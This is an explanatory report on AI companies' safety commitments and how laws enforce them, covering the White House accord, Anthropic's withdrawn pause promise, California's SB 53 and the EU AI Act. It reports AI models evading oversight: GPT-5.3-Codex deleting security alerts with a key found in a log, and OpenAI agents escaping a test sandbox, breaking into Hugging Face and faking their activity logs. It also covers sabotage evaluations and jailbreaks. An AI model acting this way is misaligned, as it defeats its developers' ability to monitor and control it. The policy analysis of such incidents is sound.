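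The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and some of its indicators reflect its own aims. Companies gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which it organised. It also grades companies on how they engage with proposed safety laws. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a group that campaigns for such laws. The institute does not publish each expert's grades, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. These are reasons not to read much into the difference between a C and a C+.

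Its finding on pause promises is more solid, because anyone can check it against the companies' published policies. The paper found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped a promise to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger limit. Anthropic did so in the third version of its safety framework. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

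These four companies were also among the top scorers in the study of the 2023 commitments, so carelessness at a few firms cannot explain the retreat. A company loses nothing by promising to pause while its models are far from the limit. By 2026 models were close to the limits, as OpenAI's Astra showed that summer. The promises weakened as it became more likely that keeping them would mean losing months of sales to rivals.

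In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three made a pause conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that others could verify. None offered to go first, as one would expect of companies in a prisoner's dilemma. The proposals also did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

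### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, after a summer of security incidents involving AI, President Trump met the heads of the main US AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, were not among the six.

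The accord has four points:

- Each company adopts internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, so that they do not hack into other systems.
- A team inside the company monitors safety and has enough authority to do so.
- An independent outside auditor assesses the company.
- An independent committee of the company's board reviews progress reports on the controls.

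The White House announced no way of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a reason to expose each other's lapses, but they can see little of what happens inside another company before a release.

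Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse of the models. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The omission matters because the commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and has done so over broken privacy promises. It is perhaps the agency best placed to penalize a company for breaking a safety promise.

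Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that left questions open. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the risks will fall only with strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

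Part of this disagreement is about whether the accord leads to a law or takes the place of one. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reported that the accord leaves room for federal legislation later. But Trump opposes such legislation, and Congress is deadlocked. A voluntary accord appeals to companies because it lets them respond to public concern at a much lower cost than a law with large penalties would.

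### What has happened since

The administration has followed up on the accord more closely than the Biden White House did on the 2023 commitments. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

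On December 3 the task force met the signatories, with SpaceX, xAI's owner, in xAI's place. They agreed on the first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
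| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be specific, suited to the companies that make them, and open to public checking. The accord is more specific than its predecessor because it sets dates, and better suited to its companies because it deals mainly with frontier developers, although Nvidia is chiefly a chip maker. By January, anyone should be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor.

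It will be harder to tell whether the auditor has any effect. The companies hire their own auditors, so they may choose lenient ones, as they might under Hadfield and Clark's proposal for private regulators. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. The deadline may require little new from OpenAI, which already had four outside groups working inside the company in November.

None of the five deadlines concerns the decision to release a model, so a company could meet them all and still release one that its auditor considered dangerous. The last deadline is also weaker than the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet. As of early December the accord had not visibly changed a release, but two months is a short time to expect that.

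### An industry standards body

Three of the signatories, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have been working on an industry standards body that could give such promises more force. They were discussing it by mid-September 2026, and Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

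*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises further details that the news site The Information published later that month. The companies hoped to launch the authority by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Certification could make it harder for a company to hire a lenient auditor, provided the companies that fund the authority do not also control its standards.

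The model for the plan is FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a firm generally cannot sell securities to the public without belonging to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, oversees it. Brokers obey FINRA because its authority has legal backing.

The AI companies had at first wanted federal oversight of their new body, according to The Information. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and the companies went ahead without federal oversight. A developer that disliked the body's standards could therefore stay out or leave, and still release its models. As of late September, the companies had not said what the body could do to a member that broke its rules.

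## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and promised to stop work on a model if it could not make the model safe enough in time. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. No government had asked for the promise or penalised the company for dropping it, so the case shows that a frontier developer may drop a costly commitment when it risks only its reputation by doing so.

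### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic built the policy from if-then commitments. If a model reached a specified capability, the company had to have specified safeguards ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

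A model crossed one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic then had to apply safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These required it to protect the model's weights more strictly and to run classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

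Anthropic switched these safeguards on in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. It was not sure the model had crossed the threshold, but acted as if it had. The safeguards were ready, so there was no pause. In its later review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said the promise had led it to develop better classifiers, and judged their cost to the company reasonable. The promise therefore probably affected how Anthropic released a model, though the company could easily afford the safeguards.

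Anthropic also loosened the policy before withdrawing the promise. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. In May, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what the ASL-3 security standard had to prevent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. This may well be right, but the company changed the requirement just as it was due to take effect.

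The higher levels were likely to be much more expensive. In 2023, Anthropic had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them later. On February 10, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy.

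### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that any developer whose models can automate AI research make a strong argument that even the best-equipped attackers could not steal those models and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard on its own.

Anthropic does commit to publishing two kinds of document. The first, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for safety work. Anthropic can change these goals and grades its own progress. In October 2026 it completed one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its weapons classifiers, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The second kind, Risk Reports, are published every three to six months. In them, Anthropic describes the dangers of its models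 and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether a report is adequate. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model above the research-automation threshold and the public version leaves out important information. They must also review one if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, asks them to, but they cannot block a release.

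Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026 and was still in force in early December, has three:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
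| Every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises covers a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless. In the earlier two-company example, a company earned more by cutting corners even when its rival was careful, so keeping the second promise could still cost Anthropic money. But that promise applies only if *all* the relevant competitors are careful, so a single competitor with a bad safety record would release Anthropic from it.

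The first two promises also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the rate of AI progress. This is a demanding test. If computing power and better algorithms together normally produced a ninefold improvement in a year, Anthropic would look for something like an 81-fold improvement. In July 2026 it added that AI tools could dramatically speed up research without meeting the test if other factors kept overall progress constant or slowing. It conceded that the threshold had been hard to define.

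If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, the new policy requires it to explain the comparison. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

### Why Anthropic says it changed course

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously.

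In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for withdrawing the promise. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had moved slowly, and Anthropic had hoped they would be helping by the time models reached dangerous levels of capability. Third, some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

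Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that another problem with the old policy was the pressure it created to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He did not think that Anthropic had made an unreasonable call. GovAI likewise points out that the more a company stands to lose by crossing a threshold, the more reason it has to find that it hasn't.

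Karnofsky had an interest in defending the company and his own rewrite, so his assurance about past decisions is weak evidence. His account of the pressure is more persuasive, because it reflects badly on a policy that Anthropic had promoted as a model for others. It also fits the company's admission in February that its judgements were becoming more subjective. Pressure on subjective judgements is a serious flaw in any pause promise that the company itself interprets, and it would remain if a law made the promise binding but left the testing to the company.

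### Commercial pressure or a more honest policy?

Critics think Anthropic kept its promise while doing so cost little and dropped it when keeping it might have lost the company money. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a question of trust, since Anthropic gave up many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. People may have taken jobs at Anthropic, or argued for delaying regulation, partly because they believed the policy was a commitment.

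An Anthropic board member defended the more flexible approach as an alternative to tying the company "to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The comparison somewhat supports the critics, because Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast when he expected to want to steer towards the Sirens, and the rope worked only because he couldn't undo it once he heard them.

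Defenders reply that a lone pause could make everyone less safe. If Anthropic stopped while careless companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research and influence policy. They also consider the new policy more honest than the alternative of keeping the old wording and defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet. Karnofsky argued that people should judge changes on their merits, without presuming that any change is bad. Had he presumed that about later revisions, he would have wanted a far less ambitious policy at the start.

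Their argument depends on Anthropic making the industry safer by being at the front of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field, and that Anthropic could still have some of this influence if it were behind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses both concessions. He thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate, so he sees less to lose if it falls behind.

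The withdrawal cannot settle which side is right, because both would have expected it. Records from before February 2026 would help more. The critics would have a much stronger case if executives had overruled staff who concluded that a model crossed a threshold, or if the board had mainly discussed lost sales. Board papers about which rivals would take the lead, and how careful those rivals were, would support the defenders. No such records are public.

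Anthropic's later conduct is the next best evidence, but it is hard to interpret because the company would lose both money and influence if it lost the lead. The useful cases are those in which a decision affects one much more than the other. In April 2026, six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic revealed that it had a model, Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit security flaws which had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. It gave up revenue by not putting the model on general sale, but its own researchers could still use Mythos, so its position in the race suffered much less. Defenders would expect a company to make that sacrifice without a binding promise, but a critic might expect it too, since a customer using Mythos for a major cyberattack would have been very bad for business.

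### The calls for a joint slowdown

The obvious way to keep rivals from carrying on during a pause is for everyone to slow down together. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signatories, who said that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

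The chief executives followed on September 12, a few days after an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned of the danger to humanity. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow down how fast they improve their models, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Hassabis added that the details still needed work.

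Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. (Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.)
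3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including a way to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and on its own. That step makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself slow anything. Amodei also limited the second step, saying that democracies should not slow down by more than their companies' lead over China's. Altman and Hassabis had supported a general direction without committing their companies to a date or a length of delay.

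*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the companies could, in principle, have slowed down whenever they liked. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do so without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal was a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but notes that his company was winning the race and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the White House's terms at the meeting that produced the September accord were for the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

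### Anthropic delays a model alone

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

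Anthropic gave up more by doing this than by keeping Mythos off the market, because a delay in training gives rivals time to catch up. The decision also weakens the argument Kaplan made in February. Anthropic made it while its rivals were free to continue, and under a policy that did not require it to wait for anyone.

Amodei described the delay as proactive and said that no incident had prompted it. But the company was under a lot of other pressure. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that more than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on November 19, the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in recent months. The timing does not establish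 whether Anthropic acted on its principles, to repair its reputation, or both.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors who thought Anthropic would lose its lead over a six-week delay should have sold, so the delay probably did Anthropic less harm than the arguments about lone pauses suggest. However, one morning's trading is weak evidence, and a rumour that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption could also have raised the price.

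In the same essay, Amodei rejected a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He proposed legislation that would, among other measures, require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. The difference roughly shows how much further the company says it would go if a law also bound its competitors.

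Anthropic has not restored the promise it dropped in February. It can end the delay at any time, and will decide in January whether to extend it. We would learn more from an extension than from the first six weeks, especially if a rival has released a stronger model by then.

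## Laws that require a published safety plan, in the United States and the European Union

Anthropic broke no law when it dropped its promise to pause, but California had already begun to make some safety promises legally enforceable. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, allows it to fine large developers that fail to publish a safety framework or to follow the one they publish. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has stricter rules.

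*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the law lets companies design their own precautions because they hold much of the technical expertise. The law also makes them disclose the evidence and gives officials some power to check it. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better laws. This can work only if companies make binding written commitments and officials find out when a company breaks them.

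### What SB 53 requires

The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later training. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The law is about "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

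- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that harms many users one at a time therefore falls outside the definition. A large developer has five main duties:

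1. It must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, and how it reviews all this before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.
2. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
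3. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models.
4. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
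5. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and in good faith.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation is and is at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

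None of these duties requires a particular level of safety. The law can punish a company for breaking the commitments in its framework, but the company can weaken them at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's February rewrite would therefore have been legal even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been its official framework under SB 53.

### The first test: GPT-5.3-Codex

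OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, five weeks after the law took effect. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the model was part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding. OpenAI therefore risked falling further behind its rivals if it delayed the release.

GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that it passed the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. OpenAI was not sure the model could seriously help attackers, but could no longer rule it out. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model succeeded in 80% of scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. In one scenario, it set off security alerts, found a key in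 a log file and used the key to delete the alerts. After OpenAI closed that loophole, the model kept trying similar things without success.

OpenAI added safeguards against customers who might use the model for hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards against the risk that the model itself might deceive OpenAI's staff or sabotage their research. According to the group, OpenAI's framework required those safeguards for any model with High cyber capability.

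OpenAI had tried to address this objection in a note in the system card. The note said that the company's framework was "ambiguous" and could seem to require these safeguards for "any internal deployment classified as High capability in cybersecurity". OpenAI had meant to require them only when such capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law.

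OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. It also conceded that its monitoring of the model's internal use, which checked the model's work only afterwards, would not have been an adequate safeguard against these dangers. Whether OpenAI broke its framework depends largely on which reading of the wording is right. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, found the documents unambiguous, as did Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler.

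Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.3-Codex a score of 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. It warned that gains like this may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm. But the tasks were short and Apollo had instructed the model to commit the sabotage, so the results don't show that the model could carry out sabotage over a long period, or that it would try without being told to. Apollo also found that the model rarely deceived anyone covertly.

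If a court accepted the critics' reading, OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defence. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its own framework. A judge could still take an honest misunderstanding into account when setting the fine.

No court has considered the question. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty over the model has become public since. OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in later versions of its framework and to speed up its work on monitoring, but it released the model as planned.

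### A thinner document for the law

Anthropic avoided such a dispute by keeping its detailed promises out of its legal framework. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project objects that this framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

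A company has good reason to keep precise promises out of its legal framework, however much its executives care about safety. The state can fine it for breaking a promise made there, while the same promise in a voluntary document earns most of the credit with customers and employees at less legal risk. OpenAI's framework for regulators, published three months after the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, commits the company not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk, but OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable.

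The law applies to voluntary documents in a limited way. If Anthropic publicly claimed to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy while secretly ignoring it, the attorney general might be able to sue over a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Openly weakening the policy would not break the rule against misleading statements.

### Incidents that no company had to report

The summer of 2026 exposed a gap in the reporting duty. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. State officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. The law recognises four types of critical safety incident, and the break-in did not clearly fit any of them:

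| Type of incident | The break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, and this causes death or injury | It hurt nobody |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | The known damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and this shows materially greater catastrophic risk | The agents were in a test, and the increase in risk is open to dispute |

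KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion appears only in the fourth type of incident, and it may not apply here. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, but the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. A regulator could have argued that the test was not designed to bring out the faking of logs. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, nevertheless told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

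The other three types exclude near misses, whether or not the model was being tested. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm. This spares companies from reporting every minor failure, but it also keeps regulators from learning about a dangerous failure while it is still easy to fix.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, and in August asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. It was the first major developer to request changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor such models if the legislature refused. The request fits the economic case for rules that bind every company, since one that discloses its failures looks worse than rivals that don't.

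The public cannot easily check the rest of the reporting system, because incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The first official count of incidents, without company names, should come in 2027. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality if the Office of Emergency Services does not analyse them and share what it learns.

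### The case for leaving the details to companies

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report and now works at OpenAI, has defended the law's lack of detailed requirements. According to Gallagher, Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best safety standards, and that people who understand the technology should take the lead.

The history of OpenAI's cyber tests supports him. In April 2025 the company introduced a test that simulates attacks on a whole network. It rebuilt another set of tests in July, partly because some tasks had become trivial, and added new network scenarios in August, November and February. If legislators had written the April tests into SB 53, those tests would have been out of date before the governor signed the bill in September.

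The only technical number legislators wrote into the law, a threshold for computing power, may also become outdated. Reason Foundation points out that a fixed threshold will miss new models that are just as capable but take less computing power to train, while still covering older, inefficient ones. To address this, the law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, but only the legislature can change it.

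Gallagher accepts that legislators should probably not write technical standards, but objects to letting companies write the standards that apply to them. In American financial reporting, a private expert body writes the accounting rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. An AI equivalent could update its tests every few months without letting OpenAI interpret its own framework. Ball's argument is a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes, but not to leave them to the company that wants to release the model.

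### What New York and Illinois add

Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, as California's SB 53 does. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that they will have to disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline gives regulators a better chance of limiting the damage, but it doesn't help if the incident falls outside the legal definition or the company hasn't noticed it.

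Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, but it goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state requires this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California regulates AI auditors but does not yet require developers to hire them. Two laws from September 2026 set criteria for independent AI verification organisations and require a state registry of auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them, arguing that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

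### What an audit can and cannot verify

An auditor with good access can establish facts that outsiders can only guess at. In February 2026, for example, Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk tests, Google replied that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests applied. It later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. An auditor could check company records to see which model customers were using, which one Google had tested, and when.

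An audit could similarly have established whether OpenAI's safety advisers saw the evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex before its release and agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. But OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so an audit could not have shown that the advisers were right if they did agree. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but passing those tests is only weak evidence of safety when the science behind them is poor.

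The result of an audit also depends on the standard the auditor uses. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework, because she believes the company wrote it to be easy to pass. An auditor who can only check a company against its own plan has no grounds to object that the plan is too weak.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They agreed to study only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They could report in detail what the agents did, but not whether managers had ignored earlier warnings. A law can prevent such restrictions by giving auditors a right of access to records and staff.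 If it only requires an audit, the company will negotiate the scope.

Even a thorough check may not change a developer's decision to release a model. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours attacking its safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different forbidden requests. Testers OpenAI brought in found six more. OpenAI judged that such jailbreaks were hard to find and that it could catch people who used them, so it released the model. It may have been right, but the testers had no say in the decision. A yearly audit would also come too late for most releases, since a developer can release several models between audits. It would mainly affect companies that expect the next auditor to find out what they did.

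### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires more than a published plan. Since August 2025, companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how companies can comply. Companies that follow its safety chapter write a safety framework, send regulators a report on each model's risks, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

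Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise companies that broke these rules. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Taking a model off the European market could cost a company more than the fine. California's attorney general can punish OpenAI for departing from its own framework, but the Commission can decide that the framework itself is inadequate.

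The Commission has not yet used these powers against a frontier developer. By mid-October 2026 it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

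Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Legislators wanted companies to be able to experiment without meeting the full requirements for a product, and an internal test of an unreleased model seems to be what they meant to exempt.

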